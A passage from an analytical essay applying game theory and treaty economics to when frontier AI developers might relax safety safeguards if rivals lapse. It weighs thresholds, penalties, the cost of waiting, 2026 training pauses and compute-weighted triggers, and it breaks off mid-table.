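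Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applies a similar test to agreements between countries. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A group of three developers meets both conditions. If one left, the other two would give up and it would get 0 instead of 0.5, while an outsider that joined would go from 3 to 1.5. A group of four fails, because a member that left would go from 1.5 to 3 while the other three carried on. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty could attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve separately. The six developers fit this pattern, as the self-enforcing group secures only half of the possible gain.

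Another of Schelling's results makes k = 4 look a little better. Once one group of holders exists, the outsiders may be able to form a second. With three holders, the three free-riders get 3 each, but they would get 3.5 each if they all restored their safeguards. With four holders, the two free-riders get 4 each and would drop to 3.5 if both joined, so they have no reason to. Schelling noted that a coalition can be too large in this sense, because the outsiders gain so much from it that they no longer want to cooperate. However, the three free-riders would face the original problem among themselves, since each would prefer the other two to join without it.

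The right threshold also depends on the number of developers. If two more companies reached the frontier and nothing else changed, three developers keeping their safeguards would still be enough to make safeguards worthwhile, but the threshold that leaves three would rise from k = 4 to k = 6. Schelling gives the example of shipowners paying for a lighthouse, who need a certain number of contributors no matter how many other ships use the light. He contrasts this with whaling, where a few crews' restraint achieves nothing if enough others hunt without limit. If AI risks are more like whaling, each new careless developer raises the number of careful ones needed, and a higher threshold may leave the remaining careful developers maintaining safeguards that no longer do much.

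OpenAI's clause poses little threat to a rival considering a lapse, because it rules out any adjustment that would meaningfully increase overall risk. That limit is good in a safety policy, but it means the clause has little of the deterrent effect that makes k = 1 attractive in the game.

### How tolerant should a group be?

The game begins with everyone cooperating, but evolutionary biologists have also asked whether the same kind of rule could spread when hardly anyone follows it yet. Boyd and Richerson's 1988 model, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarize it, predicts that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless their members are very closely related. Six developers are within that limit, but the figure doesn't apply directly to companies because they don't inherit their strategies.

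*A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) examines how the number of cooperators a rule requires affects whether the rule can spread. Individuals in the model cooperate in the first round and continue only if at least a set fraction of the group has cooperated. A rare cooperator among defectors cooperates once at a loss, so the rule can spread only if cooperators tend to end up in the same groups, as relatives do because they often live together. Modest relatedness was enough for rules that required only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but rules that required nearly everyone could spread only with high relatedness.

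A tolerant clause is easier to start than a strict one. Suppose each of D's five rivals has an independent 30% chance of being willing to adopt some new safeguard if enough others do. Under k = 1, D needs all five to be willing, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Under k = 4, it needs at least two, which has a probability of 47%. This advantage matters more for expensive measures that few developers have tried, or for rebuilding cooperation after a collapse, than for misuse filters, which the leading developers already have. A group might reasonably begin with a high k and lower it once most developers had joined.

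*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* offers some support for a moderate threshold. It models groups of ten, drawn from a population of 60, whose members judge whole groups by a common standard and misread others' behaviour 5% of the time. Raising the standard from relaxed to moderate let cooperation survive under harder conditions, but the improvement stopped beyond a critical point. This is probably because a very lax standard lets free-riders through and a very strict one punishes groups for errors. Judging a group's reputation is different from deciding when to drop a safeguard, but the same reasoning would apply to both.

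The harm from tolerating a lapse also depends on the type of risk. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* deals with projects that succeed only if enough people contribute. When a project needs almost everyone, cooperation can be stable even if contributing takes a large sacrifice, because each person knows that the project will probably fail without them. Suppose the six developers got their 6 units of benefit only if all six kept their safeguards, as with a weakest-link risk. A developer that lapsed would immediately see its payoff fall from 3.5 to 0. It would have no reason to free-ride, so its rivals would not need a trigger to deter it. Free-riding is a problem mainly for risks that add up across companies, where one lapse leaves most of the benefit in place.

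### Retaliation in a race

The six-developer game has no finish line, but companies may believe that the first to build a very powerful system will gain a lasting advantage. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race much like the one in Domingos and Han's later experiment, with a regular income, a large prize for the winner, and a risk that unsafe teams lose everything in a disaster. The model's teams copy whichever strategies earn the most, whereas people made the choices in the experiment.

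The model includes a single-lapse trigger. In the version with many teams, a conditionally safe team starts out safe and stays safe only if every team in its group was safe in the previous round. Han and colleagues compared this strategy with always being safe and always being unsafe, but didn't include a trigger that requires two or more unsafe teams (k = 2 or higher).

In a short race, the trigger did not affect how high the risk of disaster had to be for safe behaviour to prevail. With two teams, the risk had to be above 78%, whether or not the safe teams would retaliate. With five teams, the threshold rose to 94%, because a larger group was more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which would then win. Han and colleagues' formula gives about 95% for six. Yet at any risk above 33%, the teams would have been better off if all were safe. Between 33% and these thresholds, each team's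 own interest leads to a result that is worse for all of them.

Retaliation fails because it comes too late. The conditional team stays safe in the first round, falls behind, and never catches up. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 safe steps. If nobody inspects the teams, the other team's retaliation lowers the unsafe team's payoff by 0.4 points per round, or about 26 points over the race.

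Retaliation matters much more in a long race, where the regular income outweighs the prize. With five teams, no inspections and the payoffs from one of Han and colleagues' examples, their formulas imply that always-safe teams prevail over unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above 99%, while conditionally safe teams prevail if it is above 17%. The 17% figure is too low, because the formulas leave out the risks a conditional team takes after it starts retaliating. If it faced the same risk of disaster as the others, the threshold would be 83%. That is still below 99%, and it is also the level above which the teams as a group do best if all of them are safe.

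The case for relaxing as soon as one rival does (k = 1) as a deterrent depends on how long developers expect the race to last. If a company believes that a lead of a few months will decide the outcome, its rivals' threat to relax won't stop it, so they lose little deterrence by choosing a higher threshold. If it expects to compete for decades, the threat can deter it. Developers probably disagree about how long the race will last, and the one that expects the shortest race is the hardest to deter.

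The model also leaves out the public. When unsafe development is best for "everyone" in the model, that means everyone in the race. In an extension, a disaster can hurt the safe teams too, but still nobody outside the race. If the model included harm to the public, safe development would become the better choice at lower levels of risk.

### Promises with penalties

A developer can respond to a rival's lapse by relaxing its own safeguards, but the rival can also be punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds punishment to the two-team version of the race. Before the race starts, each team can promise to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. If a team breaks a binding promise, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that never promised can be unsafe without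 punishment.

One penalty in the model reduced the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team, and slowed the punisher by only 0.3. With this penalty and an intermediate risk of disaster, teams that made promises and punished violations became the most common kind, and unsafe development was rarer than without promises. When the penalty slowed the punisher as much as the violator, some teams made promises they didn't intend to keep. Penalties from an outside institution produced similar results, without any team having to give up speed to impose them.

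The successful punishers developed unsafely against anyone who refused to promise, so they combined a k = 1 response to refusal with a separate penalty for cheating. That penalty cut a rival's speed by two thirds while reducing the punisher's own by less than a third, and a developer has no obvious way to do this. The model shows that targeted penalties could work if they were available, but not whether they are.

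A promise can also depend on how many others join. In experiments by the economists Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler, published in 2018, participants could offer to contribute to a shared project if at least a certain number of people contributed in total. Contributions were higher than under ordinary voluntary giving. If all six developers offered to keep their safeguards only if all six did, none could free-ride, because a single refusal would cancel the deal. If they required only three, three could stay out without cancelling it. As in the game, a higher threshold limits free-riding but makes the deal easier to break.

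In the experiments, the rules of the scheme carried out people's offers automatically, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their policies. A contract with a third party would come closer to binding them. Each developer could deposit money that it would forfeit if an auditor found that it had lapsed, and the deposits would take effect only once enough companies had signed up.

### Penalizing a lapse without copying it

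Relaxing safeguards to punish a rival also hurts the companies that do it. In the six-developer game, a company that lapses alone gets 5 per round, while each of the five that keep their safeguards gets 2.5. If those five respond by relaxing, the company that lapsed first loses 5 and they lose 12.5 in total. They also expose the public to five more unguarded models. A fine of 5 would hurt the company that lapsed just as much without reducing the others' payoffs.

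Even a small penalty changes the game considerably. Lapsing brings a developer 1.5 per round, so any penalty above 1.5 per round removes the reason to do it. The threshold then no longer affects deterrence, and developers could set k as high as protection against accidents required. A penalty of 1 is not enough to do this, but it reduces the gain from lapsing to 0.5. Suppose a developer expects to pay this penalty in the round in which it lapses, and not after the others have relaxed as well. The patience that holders need falls at every threshold:

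| Threshold | Smallest w without a penalty | Smallest w with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| k = 2 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| k = 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| k = 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the penalty, the holders need no more patience at k = 4 than they did at k = 3 without it. This is the best reply to the worry about free-riding. Rivals that tolerate a lapse promise only to keep their own safeguards, so the company that lapsed can still be penalized.

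Customers could impose such a penalty. A bank or hospital might refuse to buy from a developer that had dropped its safeguards, especially if the buyer could be liable for the results. The race model of Han, Pereira and colleagues includes a similar penalty, in which a team caught developing unsafely earns nothing from its products in that round. A high enough chance of being caught made safe behaviour prevail in a long race. It made little difference in a short race, even when the lost sales continued for several rounds, because the final prize was worth so much more. Customers may also prefer a model with fewer restrictions. They have much more reason to care whether a model leaks their data than whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

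Governments can impose larger penalties, whatever the developer's customers want. They could fine a company that lapsed, exclude it from public contracts or order it to withdraw the model. This would also avoid the question of which rival should bear the burden of punishing it. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' model, some teams kept their promises but left the punishing to others, and companies would be tempted to do the same. If C, E and F can rely on D to complain to regulators and testify against A, they may prefer to stay on good terms with A.

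Cutting a lapsed company off from shared safety information would do the other developers little harm, but it could make matters worse, since a company that has just dropped its safeguards most needs to know about a newly discovered way around its filters. The other developers could instead keep sending urgent warnings and withhold research that would mainly save the company money. Competitors would also need legal advice before agreeing to cut off a rival, because such an agreement raises the same antitrust concerns as shared thresholds.

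Some evidence suggests that people punish free-riders even when they gain nothing by it. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data in which people punished those who failed to cooperate, even those they would not deal with again. Employees, journalists and customers might also punish a lapse, though a board with duties to its shareholders might not.

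Penalties of this kind probably weaken as lapses accumulate. Schelling noticed that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet could look timid, while nobody thought that of a baseball player whose league required one. Similarly, a developer without safeguards could stand out if it is the only one, and its customers have five careful companies to turn to. Once three developers have lapsed, going without safeguards looks normal, and a government that excluded all three from its contracts would lose half its suppliers. Outside penalties therefore do most to discourage the first lapse, which a threshold above k = 1 leaves unanswered. They offer much less protection at k = 4, where the developers that still have safeguards also have the least to lose by dropping them.

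## What does a developer lose while it waits?

In the six-developer game, a company that keeps its safeguards earns the same amount every round, no matter how long its rivals have gone without theirs. A real company could fall further behind each month. Its loss from waiting is how far it falls behind rivals that have relaxed their safeguards before its own condition for relaxing is met.

### How fast the gap grows

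Suppose A relaxes its safeguards and D, with k = 3, keeps its own. If A gains g extra months of progress on D every month, D falls another g × T months behind over a wait of T months. If D can tolerate falling another three months behind, it can wait 20 months when g = 0.15 but only six months when g = 0.5.

A higher threshold increases this loss by lengthening T. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of lapsing in a year, as assumed earlier, and no lapsed rival restores its safeguards, D would wait on average about 28 months after A's lapse for a second rival to lapse and about 66 months for a third. To stay within three months of A for that long, D would need g to be below about 0.11 with k = 2, or about 0.045 with k = 3. So D can keep a high threshold without falling far behind only if its safeguards barely slow it down or other rivals soon follow A.

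The simple formula assumes that A's monthly gain stays the same. But if A uses its better model to write code and run experiments, its lead speeds up its progress. Suppose that every month, the gap grows by an extra 0.1 months for each month of lead A already has. If r is this rate, the gap after T months is (g/r) × (e^(rT) − 1), which grows faster over time.

D can also learn from A. If D recovers a tenth of the gap each month by copying what has worked (r = 0.1), the gap is (g/r) × (1 − e^(−rT)) and never exceeds g/r. The table shows how long D can wait before it is three months behind.

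| How the gap behaves | g = 0.15 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at a steady rate | 20 months | 6 months |
| A's lead makes A faster (r = 0.1) | 11 months | 4.7 months |
| D learns from A (r = 0.1) | No limit, since the gap levels off at 1.5 months | 9.2 months |

Both effects probably occur together, and nobody knows which is larger. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that A's lead could help it get further ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

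The best evidence that a developer can gain by being behind comes from China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. These developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy specialised training data a few months after the leaders for much less, and use methods that others have already paid to test.

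D could use some of these methods to keep up with A, but A can make this harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90–99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around it. If A keeps its best model for internal use, D has even less to learn from.

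### Cheap and costly safeguards

Safeguards differ greatly in how much they slow a company down. A misuse filter leaves researchers free to work on the next model, so its g is close to zero. It may, however, drive away customers whose harmless requests it blocks. D could keep its filters through several lapses by rivals and fall only slightly behind in research.

Monitoring and safety research take computing power away from other work. OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring was roughly 20%. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. In the filing, the company called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear.

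An estimate from IFP, an American think tank, can be used to convert such figures roughly into months. ChinaTalk reports that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that IFP thinks this advantage alone should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, a company that diverted 6% of its computing power would fall about nine days behind, and one whose monitoring added 20% to the cost of everything it did would fall just under a month behind.

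These would be one-off losses. A company that always trains with 6% less computing power than its rivals stays about nine days behind them, if computing power alone determines capability. The gap could still grow if running fewer experiments also slowed the discovery of better methods. But the estimate suggests that D could sustain its monitoring long after A had stopped.

The progress a developer loses to strong security for model weights is harder to measure. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* lists some of Anthropic's security work in 2026. The company moved dozens of specialists to security projects and began moving more than 100 others, fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and built isolated computing environments that restrict access to model weights. Those people could have been doing other work, but Anthropic did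 not say how many months of progress it lost as a result.

Delays take the most time, especially if they recur. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. If a company trained four such models a year and stopped all capability research during each wait, it would lose 56 days a year, or g = 0.15. Anthropic can keep working with its older models during the wait, so its real figure should be much lower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and a company that waited that long while its rivals did not could lose a good deal more.

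### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions "a real competitive cost" from the September pause but gives no figure. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said that month that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, but that competitive pressure in America should never justify recklessness.

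Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. If that lead was four months and Anthropic lost half of it, g would have been 0.5, although Amodei gave neither number. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally while it waited, so it may have lost more in sales than in research.

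In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls Anthropic's November delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it in January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. According to Profile, smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is.

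Customer spending shows little sign of damage so far. Vercel runs a gateway that lets software developers switch easily between AI companies, so a loss of customers should appear there early. Anthropic, which temporarily slowed some of its own work over the summer, received 65.1% of spending through the gateway in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, and 64% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. OpenAI's Astra reached the gateway in September, after the August pause, and took 7.7% of all spending in its first 12 days, more than twice the share of Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released at the same price two days earlier.

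Anthropic did lose ground later on another platform, OpenRouter. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that on one Sunday after Google's November 18 launch of its Neon model, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. A month earlier, only about a quarter of their spending on the two companies had gone to Google. But Neon was also 25% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and Anthropic still received 55% of what large businesses spent on access to models, compared with 9% for Google.

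Anthropic's revenue doesn't isolate the losses from caution either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth for the company. He attributes the slow growth to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, concerns about how one of them retained data, and the strength of Astra, and says some people also blame the season.

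Investors seemed unworried by the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because of a change to a stock index. Some investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

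It is too early to measure the cost of the training pauses. Customers in November were buying models that Anthropic had already trained, so delaying the next one can't affect sales until the date Anthropic would have released it. Even then, lost sales could be due to a weak model or a rival's low prices rather than the pauses.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had lasted roughly six months. By March 2024, however, Anthropic had the most capable model available by some measures. One success doesn't show that most companies could recover from such a delay, and a company that failed to catch up would have attracted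 much less attention.

### How large are the leads?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei set a limit on the second step, warning that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

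In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He put the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. The extra year or two he hoped for in September is at least as long as that lead, so his own limit would rule out most of it unless China slowed as well.

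Other estimates of the lead are broadly similar. ChinaTalk cites an average of about seven months from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. In April, Chan told a congressional committee that China's best models were several months or more behind. Euronews (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at just 2.7% in March, but that is a difference in performance scores, which could still take months to close.

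ChinaTalk estimated in December that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Suppose American companies slowed down and lost 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, they would end up five or six months ahead. If they lost everything they gain by following, they would still be one or two months behind. The result would probably be between the two, because Chinese developers could still copy what American companies produced at a slower pace.

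How much a developer loses also depends on the kind of slowdown. If American developers kept training but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and according to ChinaTalk the true gap might not shrink at all. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. IFP estimates that halving American computing power would reduce the American advantage in computing power from 16 times to eight and shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

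This argument is much stronger for a whole country than for D. If every leading American company held back its models, their followers would have little to copy, but if only D did, those followers could copy A's. D's closest rivals are likely to be American companies with similar resources rather than Chinese companies with a sixteenth of the computing power. So a lead over China that would let the United States slow down safely may give D no time to wait for A.

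### Would a lone pause put the least careful in charge?

Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, and many employees in the industry share its doubts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition accepting that "intense competitive pressure" made it impractical for any company to slow down alone.

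Later events suggest this claim was too strong for short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training, yet remained at the frontier. We can't tell from their pauses whether a company could do the same for 20 months, or for the five and a half years that D might have to wait for a third lapse.

It is also unclear how much influence a company loses when it loses its lead. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt its safety practices to attract employees and customers. He says this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent from behind. thezvi, who thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, argues that Anthropic could therefore pursue it from second place. If they are right, falling three months behind would reduce D's influence but not end it.

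mtslive, in *America First*, makes a related point about China: if its developers depend on American models for their progress, they may not be able to overtake when those models stop improving. Against this, ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. They are also closest to the American frontier there, and a model that does this well can help build its successor. An early loss in coding could therefore become a larger one elsewhere.

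Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that better estimates would settle the argument. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, and no one had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, no measured lead will be enough. She also thinks many fears about China rest on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

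Waiting is therefore easiest to justify when D loses little by keeping the safeguard, or when D expects the wait to be short. It is hardest to justify when D must give up months of training, with no known end to the wait, while A uses its models to move faster. A developer that wants a high threshold has good reason to limit such losses in advance.

### A maximum waiting period

D could set k = 3 but add that it may relax anyway once any rival has been without safeguards for six months. At g = 0.5, this would cap its loss at three months. It would also keep the main advantage of a higher threshold, since D would ignore any mistake that a rival corrected within six months.

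But if A lapses deliberately and never restores its safeguards, D can relax its own after six months even though no other company has lapsed. For a lasting lapse, D's clause is therefore a single-lapse trigger (k = 1) with a six-month delay. Starting the clock at the second lapse would avoid this, but D would then wait indefinitely if A remained the only company to lapse.

The time limit restores some deterrence. In the six-developer game, with one-month rounds and w = 0.95, keeping safeguards while everyone else does is worth 70 in total. Under k = 3 without a limit, a company that lapses alone gets 5 a month indefinitely, which is worth 100. If the others all relax after six months, its gain ends then and totals only about 26. Any limit up to 23 months would make a lone lapse worth less than keeping safeguards.

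That result holds only if the other five keep their safeguards until the limit. Suppose they all know that everyone will relax on July 1. In June, each can gain 1.5 by relaxing a month early and has no future cooperation to lose. If they all expect this, they have no reason to wait through May either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first month after A's lapse, so companies willing to rewrite their policies could relax immediately after one lapse despite the six-month limit.

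A shared expiry date also removes a chance to stop the cascade. If everyone had k = 3, the group could keep its safeguards after A's lapse if there were no time limit, but a shared date would free all five to relax on the same day. D could reduce this danger by treating the date as a review and extending its safeguards for a further fixed period unless it could show that it was losing too much by waiting. Choosing different dates would also help.

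### Leaving when the gap gets too wide

D could instead keep its safeguards until it had fallen a set number of months behind. This ties the decision to relax them to the harm D is worried about. The less the safeguards slowed D down, the longer it would keep them, and if they didn't slow it down at all, it would keep them indefinitely.

Anthropic's lead commitment is a stricter version of this idea, because it can end before Anthropic has fallen behind anyone. Amodei applies similar reasoning to a whole country by limiting any slowdown to the size of its lead over China.

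If a developer may relax its safeguards once it falls too far behind, one lapse is enough whenever the rival that lapses is already far enough ahead. In the six-company example, A has twice as much frontier compute as D. By IFP's estimate, that difference alone would put A about 3.25 months ahead before anyone lapsed. If D could relax once it was three months behind, it could do so as soon as A lapsed, even with k = 3.

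D could avoid this by counting only the months it had lost since the lapse. It would then have to separate the time lost to its safeguards from the time lost to a bad model, a chip shortage or a rival's good idea. A three-month limit is also about as long as the normal gap between American companies, so D could easily mistake ordinary competition for the effects of a lapse.

The gap is also hard to measure. Epoch dates models by their public release, but according to a ChinaTalk article, this understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese developers do. A two-month error would be serious for a three-month limit. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could also assume that its rival had a much better unreleased model.

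Even when companies measure their losses accurately, one lapse can start a cascade if some companies lose progress faster than others. Suppose each company may relax its safeguards once three others have (k = 3), or once it has lost three months of progress. Only A wants to relax its safeguards. When it does, F loses 0.75 months of progress per month, E loses 0.5 and D loses 0.15. F reaches the three-month limit and relaxes its safeguards after four months, and E does the same after six. Three companies have then lapsed, so D may follow, although its own losses would not have reached the limit for 20 months.

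Excluding E and F from the count because they left under an exit clause would formally stop this chain, but it would be hard to defend if their models were now as dangerous and unguarded as A's. D could instead require at least two rivals to lapse for their own reasons before either exit applied. This would rule out a return to k = 1, but it would leave D exposed if A lapsed alone and kept increasing its lead. Any exit that protects D from a lone rival must eventually let D relax its safeguards because of that rival's lapse alone.

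D can still limit what it gives up at that point. Suppose it loses half a month of progress every month to its safeguards, nearly all of it from delays to training. After five months, D is 2.5 months behind. If it then ends the delays but keeps its filters and monitoring, and g falls to 0.05, it can wait another ten months before reaching its three-month limit. By then a second rival may have lapsed, or A may have restored its safeguards. D should be more reluctant to weaken its security than to end delays, because it can restart a delay later but can't recover stolen weights.

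## Should rivals be counted by number or by share of compute?

In the six-company example, a count threshold gives F, with 5% of frontier compute, the same weight as A, with 30%. Weighting rivals by compute corrects this if D is worried about competition, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. But compute share is a poor measure of dangers that one small company can create for everyone, such as by openly releasing a dangerous model.

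### Five rivals of unequal size

Suppose D counts only its rivals' compute. A then holds 35% of the total, B 25%, C 20%, E 12% and F 8%. The table compares a count of two lapsed rivals with two compute-share thresholds and with a double condition that requires both two lapsed rivals and one third of the compute.

| Who has lapsed | Combined share | Two rivals (k = 2) | One third | 45% | Two rivals and one third |
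|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | No | Yes | No | No |
| B and F | 33% | Yes | No | No | No |
| A and F | 43% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B and C | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, E and F | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

At a threshold of one third, A's lapse alone releases D, but without A, more than one rival must lapse. At 45%, no single rival's lapse releases D, and even lapses by the three smallest rivals together do not. Under a threshold of two rivals, D would have been released as soon as the second of those three lapsed.

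The double condition stops D from relaxing because of A alone. Six of the ten possible pairs meet it: A with any of the other four, B with C, and B with E (37%). The pairs that fall short are B and F, C and E (32%), C and F (28%), and E and F (20%). Any three rivals meet it, since even the three smallest have 40%. D would therefore wait for two lapses if the rivals were large and three if they were small. The Kyoto Protocol had the same kind of double condition for entering into force.

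### When one company decides

A weighted trigger works like a weighted vote in which each lapse is a vote to release D. Mathematicians have studied such votes, mostly in parliaments and international bodies, and found that a voter's power can differ a good deal from its weight. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) traces this result to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and notes that power also depends on the quota, which here is D's threshold. In an example from Scottish politics, Moravian University calculates that the Liberal Democrats had no more power than the Greens, despite having 14 more seats.

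That calculation uses the Banzhaf index. Each of D's five rivals either lapses or doesn't, which gives 32 combinations. A rival is decisive in a combination if the trigger would be met with its lapse but not without it, and its index is its share of all the decisive cases. With the trigger at one third, there are 21 such cases, and A accounts for nine of them, or 43%.

| Rival | Share of compute | Power at k = 2 | Power at one third | Power at 45% | Power at two rivals and one third |
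|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 20% | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| E | 12% | 20% | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| F | 8% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

With a threshold of one third, C has no more power than E, although it has two thirds more compute. With a threshold of 45%, power happens to follow compute closely, and the double condition gives a similar result. The index describes the rule and can't be used to predict who will lapse. It treats all 32 combinations as equally likely, but they wouldn't be if the same shock hit several companies.

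*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of voting at the International Monetary Fund, advises against using an alternative index, the Shapley-Shubik index, for bodies with a few large members and many small ones, because it tends to understate the largest member's influence. The AI industry is structured roughly this way.

One company can end up deciding the outcome alone. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) defines a dictator as a player that can win alone when nobody else can affect the result. For a rival to be D's dictator, its share must reach D's threshold while the others' combined share falls short, which is possible only if it holds more than half of the compute. Suppose A grew to 60% and D's threshold was 45%. D could relax its safeguards if A did, but would have to keep them even if the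 other four all relaxed theirs, because those four would hold only 40%.

With a 35% share, A can't both release D alone and veto its release, as a dictator could, but it can have one of these powers. A can release D alone if the threshold is 35% or lower, and it has a veto if the threshold is above 65%, because the others can't reach that without A. Also requiring at least two rivals to lapse would remove A's power to release D alone but not its veto. For example, if A had 60% and the threshold were 45%, D would need A and one other company to lapse, and four lapses without A would not be enough.

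### What would D measure?

D's clause would also have to define frontier compute precisely enough to be measured. Counting the chips each company owns would give little weight to a lapse by OpenAI and make Oracle a major AI developer. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all of what they use. Counting only rented chips would undercount Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies.

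D could instead compare each company's largest training run, but a bigger run doesn't always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed people, and quotes an Epoch analyst who believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then broke OpenAI's pattern of making each generation about 100 times larger than the last. Comparing final runs would also leave out experiments and other research, which Epoch estimated used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

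Data for this measure have also become scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. For closed models released in 2026, it appears that no developer has published a training compute figure and no research institute has published an estimate. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", but that is an informal guess.

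The most useful measure is all the compute a developer uses for research, training and serving customers, whether or not it owns the hardware. D may still want to separate these uses. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its budget on research and training. If D is mainly worried about rivals building the next model first, it should give more weight to compute used for research and training.

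### Could a developer apply such a trigger today?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives the latest public figures for total compute use. It covers five American developers at the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same theoretical computing power as a developer's mix of chips. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch's central estimates.

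| Developer | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of Anthropic's four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | – |
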